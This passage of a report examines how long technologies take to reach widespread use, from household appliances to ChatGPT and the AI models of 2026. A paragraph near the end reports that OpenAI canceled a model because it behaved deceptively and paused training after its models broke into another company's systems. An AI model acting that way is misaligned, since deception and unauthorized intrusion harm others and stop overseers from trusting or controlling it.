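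| Nuclear power | France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind power | Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Cathode-ray television | US | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 44 |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
| Solar power | Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Car | US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |
| LED bulb | UK | 1992 | 2002 | not by 2016 | more than 24 |

The median time from invention to widespread use was 32 years. The median was 18 years from invention to launch, and another 18 from launch to widespread use. These don't add up to 32 because the medians of two stages need not sum to the median of the whole. Power plants took longer, with a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for everything else.

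The published overall median of 32 years is probably a little too low. LED bulbs had not reached widespread use by 2016, when they made up 0.6 percent of the lights in British homes. The 32-year figure can be reproduced only by counting them as having taken 24 years, which is just the time until the data ended. The median for the other twelve technologies is about 35 years.

The car's 69 years surprised Gross and colleagues, since Americans took to cars early in the twentieth century. The duration is so long because of the 20 percent rule. American households had 258 million vehicles in 2014, the highest number up to then, and they had passed a fifth of that number only in 1954. The same calculation done in 1954, when the highest number so far was 53 million, would have set the threshold at about 11 million. The country passed that number in the early 1920s, so the car would have needed fewer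 than 40 years. Under this rule, the measured duration grows as a technology's market keeps growing.

The same rule makes recent products appear to spread faster. For technologies whose use is still growing, Gross and colleagues use the latest count in place of the unknown peak. For example, they calculate that mobile phones passed the threshold in 1999, based on the 377 million subscriptions in the United States in 2015. If subscriptions later doubled, the threshold would double too, and the date would move later than 1999.

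Bento and Wilson chose an earlier end point in their study of 16 energy technologies, from the steam engine to the mobile phone. They measured the "formative phase", when a technology is on sale but not yet established. This phase starts with the first commercial use that leads to a continuing series of products, rather than a single sale, and ends when 2.5 percent of potential users have adopted the technology. The sociologist Everett Rogers used that share to define "innovators", the people who try new things first.

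The formative phase averaged 22 years. It lasted 4 years for fluid catalytic cracking, a way of refining oil, and 85 for the stationary steam engine. Without the steam engine, the average falls to 18 years.

Bento and Wilson also tried other reasonable start and end points, such as starting at the first prototype or ending when the number of manufacturers peaked. For the same technologies, using the earliest start and latest end for each more than tripled the average, from 22 years to 75. For the car, the time rose from 23 years to 82.

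*Innovations' Origins* (Golder, Shacham and Mitra, 2009) starts even earlier, at the first concept. It followed 29 radical innovations from there to the mass market and found that this took at least 50 years on average. Since an idea may exist for decades before anyone can build it, this figure is a poor guide to how much time people have to prepare once a working version exists.

### How the studies date the same product

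Several products appear in more than one of these samples, so we can see where the differences come from. The table lists each group's dates in order. Kohli and colleagues give the dates of the last patent and the launch, and Bayus and colleagues give those of the launch and the takeoff. Gross and colleagues give the dates of the invention, the launch and when use reached 20 percent of its peak. Bento and Wilson give the dates of the launch and when the product reached 2.5 percent of potential users.

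| Product | Kohli and colleagues | Bayus and colleagues | Gross and colleagues | Bento and Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave oven | 1945, 1955 | 1970, 1976 | | |
| Dishwasher | 1889, 1912 | 1915, 1945 | | |
| Vacuum cleaner | 1907, 1908 | 1911, 1934 | | |
| Washing machine | 1906, 1910 | 1921, 1933 | | 1908, 1923 |
| Video recorder | 1958, 1975 | 1974, 1980 | 1956, 1975, 1983 | |
| Mobile phone | 1970, 1983 | 1983, 1986 | 1970, 1983, 1999 | 1979, 1993 |
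| Car | | 1890, 1909 | 1885, 1908, 1954 | 1888, 1911 |

Published estimates of how long the video recorder took to reach the market or spread include 17, 6 and 27 years. These can all be correct because the first runs from patent to launch, the second from launch to sales takeoff, and the third from invention to widespread use. Researchers largely agree on the dates. They put the invention in 1956 or 1958 and the launch in 1974 or 1975. Sales in the United States took off in 1980, and use in Britain reached a fifth of its peak in 1983.

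Kohli and colleagues date the dishwasher's launch to 1912 and treat it as the start of substantial sales, while Bayus and colleagues date it to 1915 and treat it as the start of thirty years of low sales. The dishwasher took off 56 years after its last patent, more than twice its incubation time. The two studies differ even more on the vacuum cleaner. Kohli and colleagues give it an incubation time of one year, among the shortest in their study, but Bayus and colleagues find 23 years of low sales before its takeoff.

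The two launch dates given for the microwave oven, 1955 and 1970, are 15 years apart. Bayus and colleagues start the home market in 1970, which is also the first year of the older study's sales figures. Counting from the 1945 patent, the oven took 10 years to reach the market and another 21 to take off if it launched in 1955, or 25 years and another 6 if it launched in 1970. The total of 31 years is more reliable than the length of either stage because it doesn't depend on the launch date.

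Two studies date the launch of the car 18 years apart. Gross and colleagues use 1908, when Ford began making the Model T, on the grounds that the American industry grew little before then. Bayus and colleagues start in 1890 and treat 1908 as the last year before sales took off.

Dates of invention vary most. Gross and colleagues date television to 1912, because the Russian scientist Boris Rosing used a cathode-ray tube as a display that year, while Kohli and colleagues choose 1927. Bento and Wilson date the first wind turbine to 1887, but Gross and colleagues start wind power 70 years later, with a Danish machine of 1957 whose three-bladed design later manufacturers followed. Someone who starts with the underlying science could date solar power to the late 1870s, when researchers established that light can produce electricity in selenium, about 75 years before the first practical silicon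 cell.

Even a clear definition of invention can be hard to apply. Gross and colleagues generally require a laboratory test before they count a technology as invented, but they date nuclear power to a British committee's proposal of 1941 and the mobile phone to the first presentation of the concept. A proposal usually comes before a working version, so these two inventions may look older than the others.

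The time to launch also depends on the country. Manufacturers sold the first large combined-cycle gas plants to Japan and France in 1970, but Britain got its first only around 1990, partly because a European rule restricted the use of gas for electricity. The plant's 46 years therefore partly reflect European energy policy. In France or Japan, the time from invention to launch would have been about 21 years.

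Given these differences, the figures give only a rough idea of how long each stage takes. The averages or medians from invention to launch are 8, 18 and 30 years, and the 8-year figure uses a deliberately late invention date. The averages or medians after launch are closer together, between 14 and 22 years, but this is at least partly a coincidence because they end at very different points: a takeoff, 2.5 percent of potential users, 20 percent of peak use, and peak sales. A forecaster who needs one figure for the time from working prototype to widespread use should probably start with the 32 years, because that study measures exactly this period, and then allow for anything from 20 years to almost 70.

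### What happened to the inventions that failed

All of these samples contain only technologies that succeeded, so they have the same survivorship bias as Patrick Collison's list of fast projects. Kohli and colleagues restricted their study to successful products, partly because data on failures are harder to find. Gross and colleagues also left out failures on purpose. The 30 products Agarwal and Bayus studied all led to successful new markets, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?* points out. Bento and Wilson chose technologies that had already reached the mass market, and suggest that researchers study failed ones next.

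Leaving out failed inventions can make forecasts too optimistic. Suppose inventors build ten new devices in the same year. Five reach the shops, after 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 years, and the other five never do. A historian who studies only the successes will report an average of 20 years and find that three out of five arrived within that time. But someone who picked one of the ten devices at random at the start would have had only a three in ten chance of choosing one that reached the shops within 20 years.

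The published figures can therefore help estimate how long a technology will take to reach wide use if it succeeds, but they can't give the probability that a new invention will get there by a certain date. Kohli and colleagues defend their sample by arguing that a manager who launches a product already assumes it will sell. A government preparing for a powerful new technology may also assume success, because it has to be ready in case the technology works.

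Leaving out failures may also distort the published average times from invention to launch, and a sample without failures can't show in which direction. Some companies launch a product quickly and withdraw it when too few people buy it. AT&T, the American telephone company, began offering its Picturephone, an early video telephone, to businesses in Pittsburgh in 1970 and gave up within a few years for lack of customers. The averages are too long if many failures reached the market faster than the successes did, but too short if most failed inventions spent decades in development.

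A technology can also succeed after many companies have failed with it. Golder and colleagues found that 76 percent of the firms that were first to sell an innovation failed to launch it in the broader market. Another firm did so instead, and the technology entered the data as a success. The fate of the company that first sells a technology is therefore weak evidence of when the technology will become common. Regulators who watched only that company would usually be watching the wrong one by the time the technology reached most of its users.

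## Have these times become shorter, and what makes a technology spread fast?

The averages in the last section mix dishwashers of the 1910s with mobile phones of the 1980s. If technologies now arrive faster than they used to, those averages are too long for new ones. Household products now seem to spread faster after launch. The evidence that inventions reach the shops sooner is much weaker, and part of the apparent speed-up comes from the way researchers collect recent cases.

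### The wait before launch

Among the 32 household products that Kohli and colleagues studied, the later ones did not have shorter waits between their last patent and their launch. The correlation between launch year and length of wait was practically zero (0.02). The vacuum cleaner of 1908 and the trash compactor of 1971 each took one year to reach the market. The CD player took 14 years, while the refrigerator, launched 70 years earlier, took eight. With only 32 products, though, the true correlation could still be about 0.3 in either direction.

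Some inventions also come long after they first become possible. In 2026 Brian Potter, of the newsletter Construction Physics, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to estimate how early people could have made a wide range of inventions. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), most useful technologies appeared fairly soon after they became possible. Powered flight, for example, needed an engine that was light for its power. Such engines existed by about 1880, so an airplane could have flown as early as the late 1880s, about fifteen years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

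An AI model estimated these dates, and they depend on which ingredients it treated as essential. In hindsight, it is easy to assume that the last part to arrive was the one holding the invention back. The list also leaves out devices that have been possible for decades but that nobody has invented yet, so the typical gap is probably longer than the study suggests. If Potter is roughly right, the best warning of a new invention is the arrival of its last missing part.

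### The years after launch

The evidence for a speed-up is better for the period after a product goes on sale. *Will It Ever Fly?* reports that household products launched before the Second World War took an average of 18 years to reach their sales takeoff, compared with six years for those launched after the war.

Kohli and colleagues also found that products launched later took less time to reach peak sales, with a correlation of −0.61 between launch year and time to peak. Barry Bayus had earlier found no such decrease. The newer result leaves out four recent products whose sales were still growing when the data ended in 1992: the video recorder, the personal computer, the CD player and the mobile phone.

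Five products launched in the 1970s had peaked by 1992, after 8.8 years on average, compared with 22 years for the products launched earlier. Four other recent products had not yet peaked. The video recorder and the personal computer had been on sale for 17 years, and the other two for nine. Counting these four as if they had peaked in 1992 raises the average for all nine to 10.7 years. The real average must be higher, so the times may have fallen by less than the correlation suggests.

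*New Product Diffusion Acceleration* avoids part of this problem by estimating how many households would eventually own each product, including products whose ownership was still rising. It covers 31 electrical household products in the United States between 1923 and 1996. A product that reached 5 percent of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual ownership. One that reached 5 percent in 1980 took half as long, an estimated 6.9 years.

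Nearly all of that change happened because households had more money to spend, the population had changed, and the later products were of different kinds. Unemployment also affected how fast people bought things. Once the study allowed for these factors, no trend remained. So a forecaster shouldn't assume that the time will halve again in the next 34 years just because it did before. An expensive product launched in a recession could still spread slowly.

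### How unfinished cases create a false trend

The four missing products are an example of *truncation bias*. Recent inventions enter the data only if they reached the market quickly, which can produce a false trend.

Suppose that half of all inventions take exactly 5 years to reach the market, the other half take 30, and this never changes. The true average is always 17.5 years. In 2000 a researcher lists every invention that has reached the market and groups them by the year of invention:

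| Year of invention | Quick half reaches the market | Slow half reaches the market | Average found in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 to 1965 | 1955 to 1970 | 1980 to 1995 | 17.5 years |
| 1980 to 1995 | 1985 to 2000 | 2010 to 2025 | 5 years |

The slow inventions in the second group are not on sale yet, so the researcher sees only the quick ones. The average time to market seems to have fallen by more than two-thirds, although inventions still take just as long.

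A better method is to compare the share of each group that reached the market within the same number of years. In this example, half of each group did so within five years, so the false trend disappears. But this method requires a list of all inventions, including those that have not been launched, and such lists are rare.

The 0.02 correlation does not have this flaw, because it groups products by the year of launch. A product launched in 1975 would have counted even if it had been invented in 1900. Studies that group technologies by the year of invention are more vulnerable, and the best-known evidence that technologies now spread faster around the world comes from such studies.

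### From one country to the rest of the world

Economists use *adoption lag* for the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a particular country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates these lags for 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries. The average was 47 years, or 45 in the journal version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010).

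Records rarely show when a country first used a technology, so the two economists worked it out from the shape of the growth curve. Use of a new technology grows steeply at first and then more slowly, so the steeper a country's curve, the more recently it probably started. For steam and motor ships, which they date from an American patent of 1788, this method gives starting dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

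In 394 of 1,278 cases, the method implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention, and Comin and Hobijn discarded those results. In the rest, they found that a technology invented ten years later than another took 4.3 fewer years on average to reach a country. The trend was about the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. They add that the trend can't continue forever, since a lag can't shrink below zero.

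*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, reports a similar change. Countries that had little of a technology caught up with the others three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies, including solar power and mobile networks. The lag averaged 41 years and was about 1.1 percent shorter for each later year of invention, so it halved roughly every 62 years. The table shows ten of the technologies.

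| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Car | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric car | 1973 | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 3G mobile network | 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile network | 2009 | 2 |

Truncation bias affects the bottom of this table most. The data on 4G end in 2023, so the longest lag they could show for any country is 14 years, compared with 69 years for solar power. A technology invented in 2009 that will take 40 years to spread isn't in the sample.

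Fink and colleagues also use different rules to date different inventions. They date solar power from the first silicon cell in a laboratory but mobile networks from the first commercial service, so the lags for mobile networks leave out the years of research and development. The data also count everyone who lives within reach of a 4G signal, which can be far more people than actually use one.

The study finds that lags fell much faster for technologies invented after 1990, by 5.7 percent a year. But only three technologies are that recent, all of them generations of mobile network. Each could reuse some of the masts, phone companies and customers of the one before. The study's summary says the lag has fallen to 15 years for technologies since 2000, which doesn't match the 7 and 2 years in its results.

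Even so, truncation probably can't explain the whole decline. Without the three mobile networks, lags still fell by about 0.9 percent for each year later that a technology was invented. The trend Comin and Hobijn found also held among technologies invented before 1950, which had more than 50 years to spread before the data ended in 2003.

Technologies of the same age can have very different lags. Fink and colleagues date both the personal computer and the electric car from 1973, but the average lag was 14 years for the personal computer and 37 years for the electric car. Differences between technologies account for about twice as much of the variation in lags as differences between countries.

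A technology can also arrive in a country long before most people there have it. Across all 31 technologies, developing countries that had adopted a technology used it only about half as intensively as rich countries did. Mobile networks were the main exception, with developing countries using 4G about a third more intensively than rich ones.

### Early buyers and imitators

The Bass model from the last section helps explain why some products spread faster than others. With the average values of *p* (independent buying) and *q* (imitation) that Kohli and colleagues found, its formula for the time to peak sales gives

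ln(0.2759 / 0.0076) / (0.0076 + 0.2759) = 3.59 / 0.2835 ≈ 12.7 years.

But the products in the sample took 19.6 years on average to peak. Most of the difference comes from two products, the electric knife and the trash compactor, which sold well immediately and peaked within three years. Their values of *p* make up nearly 60 percent of the total for all 32 products and pull the average far above the median of about 0.0015. With the median, the formula gives 18.8 years.

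In this more typical case, doubling *p* brings the peak in sales forward from 18.8 years to 16.2, while doubling *q* brings it forward to 10.7. Stronger influence from existing users therefore speeds up a product's spread much more than a few extra enthusiasts at the start. Color television had one of the lowest values of *p* in the sample but one of the highest of *q*, and its sales peaked after 14 years.

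Imitation was strongest for consumer electronics, where *q* averaged 0.34, compared with 0.24 for kitchen and household goods. One likely reason is that many electronic products improve as more people own them. Record companies issue more CDs when more homes have a CD player, and the larger choice attracts new buyers. Over time, *q* rose but *p* did not, so the rise in *q* explains why later products in the sample peaked sooner.

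### Price and rival firms

Price is the most obvious reason people put off buying. Sales of the postwar products in *Will It Ever Fly?* took off when the price had fallen to 63 percent of its launch level on average, often near a round price such as $1,000, $500 or $100. At that point, only 1.7 percent of households owned the product.

*New Product Diffusion Acceleration* likewise found that expensive products spread at a different speed from cheap ones. Kohli and colleagues thought that low prices helped household goods too, because their average *p* was twice that of large appliances or electronics. But that comparison depends on one product, the electric knife. Without it, the average for household goods falls from 0.0115 to 0.0030, below that of electronics.

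Agarwal and Bayus argue in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* that rival firms matter more than price to a product's takeoff. In every market they studied, the number of competing firms rose before sales took off. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, competitors could cause this by improving the product, adapting it to particular customers, advertising it, and building up the shops and infrastructure it needs. Sales of turbojet engines grew even while their price was rising, so a lower price can't have caused that growth.

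It is hard to tell which of these comes first. Firms enter a market when they expect it to grow, so the new competitors may be a sign of the coming takeoff as well as a cause. Prices have a similar problem, as *Will It Ever Fly?* acknowledges, because they fall when factories produce more. Either way, a sudden increase in the number of firms selling a new technology is a useful signal for a government that only wants a warning.

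### What a product needs around it

Some products work on their own, while others need broadcasts, networks or repair shops. Among the eleven electronic products in the older study, radio, black-and-white television, the video recorder, the CD player, the personal computer and the mobile phone all depended on new content, software or other users. Each took 12 to 17 years to get from the last patent to launch. The calculator and the digital watch didn't depend on any of these, and the calculator took five years and the watch nine. The cassette deck is an exception, since it needed tapes but took only three years.

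Products that need expensive infrastructure can spread quickly once it exists. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* found that radio, television and mobile phones spread faster than other products after they reached 5 percent of households. By then companies had built many of the transmitters, and a new customer needed only a receiver or a phone. Early figures for such a technology can therefore mislead, because very rapid growth may follow years of slow growth.

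A product that replaces a familiar one has an easier start. Color television could use the habits, shops and much of the broadcasting system created for black-and-white television, and it went from its last patent to peak sales in half the time. Philippe Gauthier, summarizing the energy study by Gross and colleagues, says that products which can use existing structures spread faster than those which need new habits and infrastructure. His examples are flat-screen televisions and mobile phones, though the first mobile phones needed a new network of masts.

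Being a simple replacement doesn't guarantee speed either. The compact fluorescent bulb fitted ordinary lamps but took 27 years from its British launch to reach a fifth of its peak use. The dishwasher needed a water supply and special soap, and its makers had to overcome doubts about whether it cleaned properly and who should do the washing up. Manufacturers made it more convenient only after launch, by adding pull-out racks.

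Sellers can also cause delays. Kohli and colleagues list several reasons a finished product may hardly sell: the inventor has no money to promote it, a law requires more tests, or suppliers can't yet make enough parts. A large company may also hold back a product that would compete with one it already sells. Removing one of these obstacles does little if another remains, which may be why the researchers found no simple rule separating fast products from slow ones.

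### Poor first versions and rapid improvement

The first version of a technology is often too poor for many people to want. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) describes this as one of four patterns he noticed while studying past breakthroughs for AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first telegraph cable across the ocean took a whole day to send a short message and failed completely after three weeks.

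Korzekwa's explanation is that inventors trying to make something work at all ignore whatever isn't essential. For example, the design Theodore Maiman used to build the first laser in 1960 was less practical than his competitors' designs but easier to get working. The first atomic bomb is the clearest exception. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly and had very little material, so its scientists solved many practical problems before the first test.

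The second pattern is fast improvement after a breakthrough. Before the laser, the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years. For more than 15 years after the laser was invented, it doubled every six months on average. Doctors performed successful eye surgery with lasers within 18 months of the invention. Once a device exists, engineers can see which parts to improve, and the easiest improvements are still available. But computer chips improved at a steady rate through several changes of technology, so a breakthrough does not always speed up improvement.

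Third, smaller advances usually come shortly before a famous one. For example, scientists used explosives to produce very intense flashes in the 1940s, before the laser. Fourth, experts tend to disagree about what will work until someone succeeds. Some Manhattan Project scientists expected the bomb to fail entirely, and few of those trying to build a laser believed in the design that won. Doubts about penicillin delayed its development by about ten years.

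These patterns suggest that people could easily underestimate a new technology, because its first version is weak and experts disagree about its prospects. They may then have little time to respond once it improves. Korzekwa expects AI to develop this way if it resembles past technologies, but he notes that a very large state project might produce a first version that is already dangerous.

Korzekwa did not test these patterns statistically, and he thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong. When AI Impacts shared the essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that most of the examples came from a project looking for sudden jumps in progress, so technologies that improved gradually, such as computers and mobile phones, were underrepresented. Korzekwa replied that the objection was basically right, and that there might never be a clear "first version"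 of an AI that changes the world.

### Does software take twenty years too?

Software needs no factory, and a company can copy it at almost no cost. One might expect it to escape most of the delays described so far. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), disagrees. He thinks people make bad predictions because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds:

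- A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Major improvements may then follow every six months or so.
- Hype can grow within months. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, and a year later they were on most of them.
- Large-scale use of a well-engineered product typically takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
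- Reshaping the world's economy takes more than 50 years of large-scale use, as with electricity in the home and container shipping.

His main example of slow software is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Commercial versions were on sale 15 years later, but Microsoft Windows became the dominant system. Linux, a free relative of Unix, appeared in 1991. Brooks notes that Microsoft adopted it only in 2012 and that it now runs most of the computers behind online services and billions of mobile devices. His hardware example is driverless cars, which he first saw in a talk in 1987 and which still make up a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco.

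The 21 years for Linux are counted to an unusual end point, its adoption by Microsoft, which sold the main competing system and so had a strong reason to delay. By 2012 most new smartphones already ran Android, which is built on Linux and had been on sale for only four years.

Other software has spread much faster than Brooks's rule allows. Facebook opened in 2004 and had a billion monthly users by 2012. WhatsApp took about seven years to reach the same number, and chatbots have gained users faster still. Each of these programs ran on computers or phones people already owned, and a person could start using it in minutes without asking anyone else to change how they worked. Facebook and WhatsApp also became more useful to people as more of their friends joined, which in the Bass model means a high *q*.

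Brooks says the delay occurs because companies wait to see how new software works for others, and many don't want to change their existing practices. A bank that replaces its central computer system has to move its records, retrain its staff and satisfy its auditors, and free copies of the program do little to shorten that work. Twenty years may be realistic for software that requires organizations to reorganize, but as a general rule it is far too long for programs that individuals can start using right away.

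Brooks chose his examples because they were slow, and Patrick Collison chose his because they were fast, so neither list gives a base rate. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, and that AI might take ten years where the car had taken fifty, Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake. The reader's view has some support, since household products spread twice as fast in 1980 as in 1946. But that change took 34 years and came largely from rising incomes and different products, so it is weak evidence for a sudden drop from fifty years to ten.

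## How fast have AI systems gone from the laboratory to users?

Chatbots spread much faster than Brooks's twenty-year rule for software implies. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022, and less than four years later it had more than a billion weekly users. But the research behind ChatGPT goes back decades, and many people who have tried a chatbot use it only occasionally. AI can therefore look very fast or fairly slow, depending on the stage. Driverless cars, which also rely on AI, have been slow at almost every stage.

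### From the first neural networks to ChatGPT

ChatGPT runs on a *language model*, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The model is a neural network, which is a huge number of simple, linked calculations. During training, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers used in these calculations, to improve the predictions.

Brooks dates the first mathematical model of a nerve cell to 1943, and the type today's networks still use to 1960. Neural networks didn't overtake other methods of labeling pictures until 2012, and he recalls that people declared the idea dead many times in between.

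In June 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that uses context by weighing each word against the others in a text. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) treat it as the breakthrough that made modern language models possible. Much of the progress in the next few years came from making the models bigger. OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million parameters in 2018, and the largest version of GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020.

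OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, within weeks of describing it in a paper. The developers had to write a program or use a website designed for experiments. ChatGPT later gave the public a simple chat window for using a newer model, which had finished training in early 2022.

| The clock starts when ... | Date | Time to ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finishes training the underlying model | early 2022 | less than a year |
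| OpenAI describes GPT-3 | May 2020 | 2½ years |
| Google researchers publish the transformer | June 2017 | 5½ years |
| neural networks overtake other methods of labeling pictures | 2012 | 10 years |
| the modern type of artificial neuron appears | 1960 | 62 years |
| the first mathematical model of a nerve cell appears | 1943 | 79 years |

ChatGPT's launch is also a debatable end point, because customers could first use a large language model of this kind in 2020. If that year counts as the market launch and ChatGPT as the takeoff, the takeoff took two and a half years, about as long as the iPod's and much less than the ten-year median for the 30 American markets that Bayus and colleagues studied.

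The time from invention to launch is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as the invention. The transformer is a reasonable candidate, since it was a working translation system in 2017. Counting from then, the wait was three years, compared with a median of 18 years in the study by Gross and colleagues. But if the transformer is seen as one improvement among many, the count could start in 1960, which would make AI slower than any technology in that study.

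### The models of 2026

A company that already runs a language model can release the next one much sooner. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was training Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests, early results suggested the model would be unusually capable. Anthropic therefore held its first 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely, to make sure it would not damage the company's own systems. Staff received an early version on February 24.

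According to the online summary *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic published the system card on April 7 and gave the model to a small number of partners to help them defend against cyberattacks. That was 42 days after internal use began. Anthropic did not release the model generally because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, though the company's safety policy did not require this restriction.

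The public got a version of the next model instead. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic updated the preview and released it in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is for general use and does not answer requests about security, biology or chemistry. Anthropic had launched it by June 10, according to a Dataconomy headline from that day. That was about 15 weeks after staff began using the preview.

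OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in a similar order but within days. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3. A limited set of organizations received the model first, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers "over the coming days" in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, 75 days after the earlier card.

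| Model | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | end of training, August 2022 | public release, March 2023 | 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | first internal use, February 24, 2026 | selected partners, April 7, 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | first internal use of Mythos Preview, February 24, 2026 | public release, by June 10, 2026 | about 15 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | selected organizations, September 2026 | paying users | days |
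| GPT-6.2 | GPT-6 Astra's system card, September 3, 2026 | its own system card, November 17, 2026 | 75 days |

These intervals start at different points, so they can't show that releases have become faster since GPT-4. They also don't measure development time, because work on one model can begin before the previous one is released. OpenAI attributed GPT-6 Astra to "years of research" in its announcement.

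The end of training has also become a less useful milestone, because training, testing and use can overlap, much as trials and manufacturing did for the COVID-19 vaccines. Anthropic saves and tests versions of a model at several points during training, and its staff started using Mythos Preview before the final version existed.

### Why a language model can launch worldwide in a day

Like other software, a chatbot needs no factory and works on devices people already own. The company has nothing to ship because the model stays on its computers, and the customer's phone or laptop only sends a question and displays the answer.

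Updates are easy for users because they keep the same app and account when OpenAI replaces a model. GPT-6 Astra therefore had an audience before it launched. But not everyone gets the best model at once. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had just over 50 million subscribers when it had more than 900 million weekly users. A release to paying users thus reaches tens of millions of people within days, while the rest may have to wait.

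Unlike a dishwasher, a chatbot also has many uses. The same program can translate a letter, correct a spreadsheet or write code. Its maker doesn't have to design and launch a separate product for each use, and one improvement to the model can help with all of them.

### What can still hold up a release

An ordinary program runs on the buyer's own computer, but a language model needs expensive chips in a data center for every answer, so costs rise with use. OpenAI measures part of this use in tokens, the short pieces of text that its models process. Other companies' software sent 200 million tokens a minute through OpenAI's models in 2023. That figure had reached 6 billion by October 2025, according to the company's 2025 conference page (OpenAI, 2025), and the company reported more than 15 billion in 2026.

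The load therefore grew 30-fold in about two years, while weekly ChatGPT users grew eightfold. Better chips can handle some of the added load. Baily and colleagues report that a 2024 Nvidia design produced roughly four times as much text for the same power as the one before. The rest requires more chips, buildings and electricity, which take far longer to add than a new version of an app takes to release.

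Test results can also delay or stop a release. According to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had canceled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model behaved deceptively. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had also paused some training after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In these cases, and with Mythos Preview, the developer itself decided to wait. Testing can therefore matter even when no law prevents a launch, but a less patient company could have gone ahead.

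### From 100 million users to 1.2 billion

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Simon Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). CTV News gives 900 million for late February 2026. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29, gives 1.2 billion. The recap calls these OpenAI's "collective" users, which may include people who use only its other products. However, Engadget quotes Altman giving the same number for ChatGPT alone.

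ChatGPT gained about 30 million weekly users a month between late 2023 and October 2025, and about the same over the following year, so its percentage growth has slowed sharply. On July 28, 2026, The Information reported that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, seven months later than OpenAI had planned. CTV News attributes the delay to stronger competition. People who moved to a rival chatbot still use AI, so one company's numbers are an imperfect guide to how fast the technology is spreading.

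ChatGPT reached a billion users in about half the time that Facebook and WhatsApp took. OpenAI's count is also stricter, because it includes only people who use its products at least once a week, while Facebook and WhatsApp counted anyone who used the service at least once a month.

It is too early to say when ChatGPT reached 20 percent of its peak use, because nobody knows the peak. Gross and colleagues use the latest count as the peak in their study. By that method, the threshold is 240 million users, which ChatGPT passed in late 2024, about two years after its launch. If everyone now online, roughly six billion people, eventually uses it, the threshold is 1.2 billion, which ChatGPT reached in under four years. Both times are far shorter than the study's 18-year median from launch to widespread use.

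### How much people actually use AI

A weekly user may ask a chatbot a single question that week or work with it all day. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts essay on the work of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text, pictures or code, in August 2024. But they used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

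Generative AI reached 40 percent of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while the personal computer reached only 20 percent within three. Narayanan and Kapoor question this popular comparison because a computer was expensive and trying a chatbot is free. They argue that by some measures, such as hours of use, AI may even have spread more slowly than the computer.

Newer surveys still find that far more workers have tried AI than rely on it. Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup survey from the last quarter of 2025, in which half of American workers had used AI at work but only 13 percent used it daily. The Pew Research Center found in September 2025 that 21 percent of workers used it for at least some of their work.

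Surveys of companies differ even more. The US Census Bureau found that about 17 percent of American firms used AI in March 2026, while the consulting firm McKinsey reported 88 percent in November 2025. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of 200,000 firms, most of them small, while McKinsey's sample contains many large corporations, which use AI much more. The Census figure is the better estimate for the typical firm, but the share of workers whose employer uses AI is higher, because large firms employ so many people.

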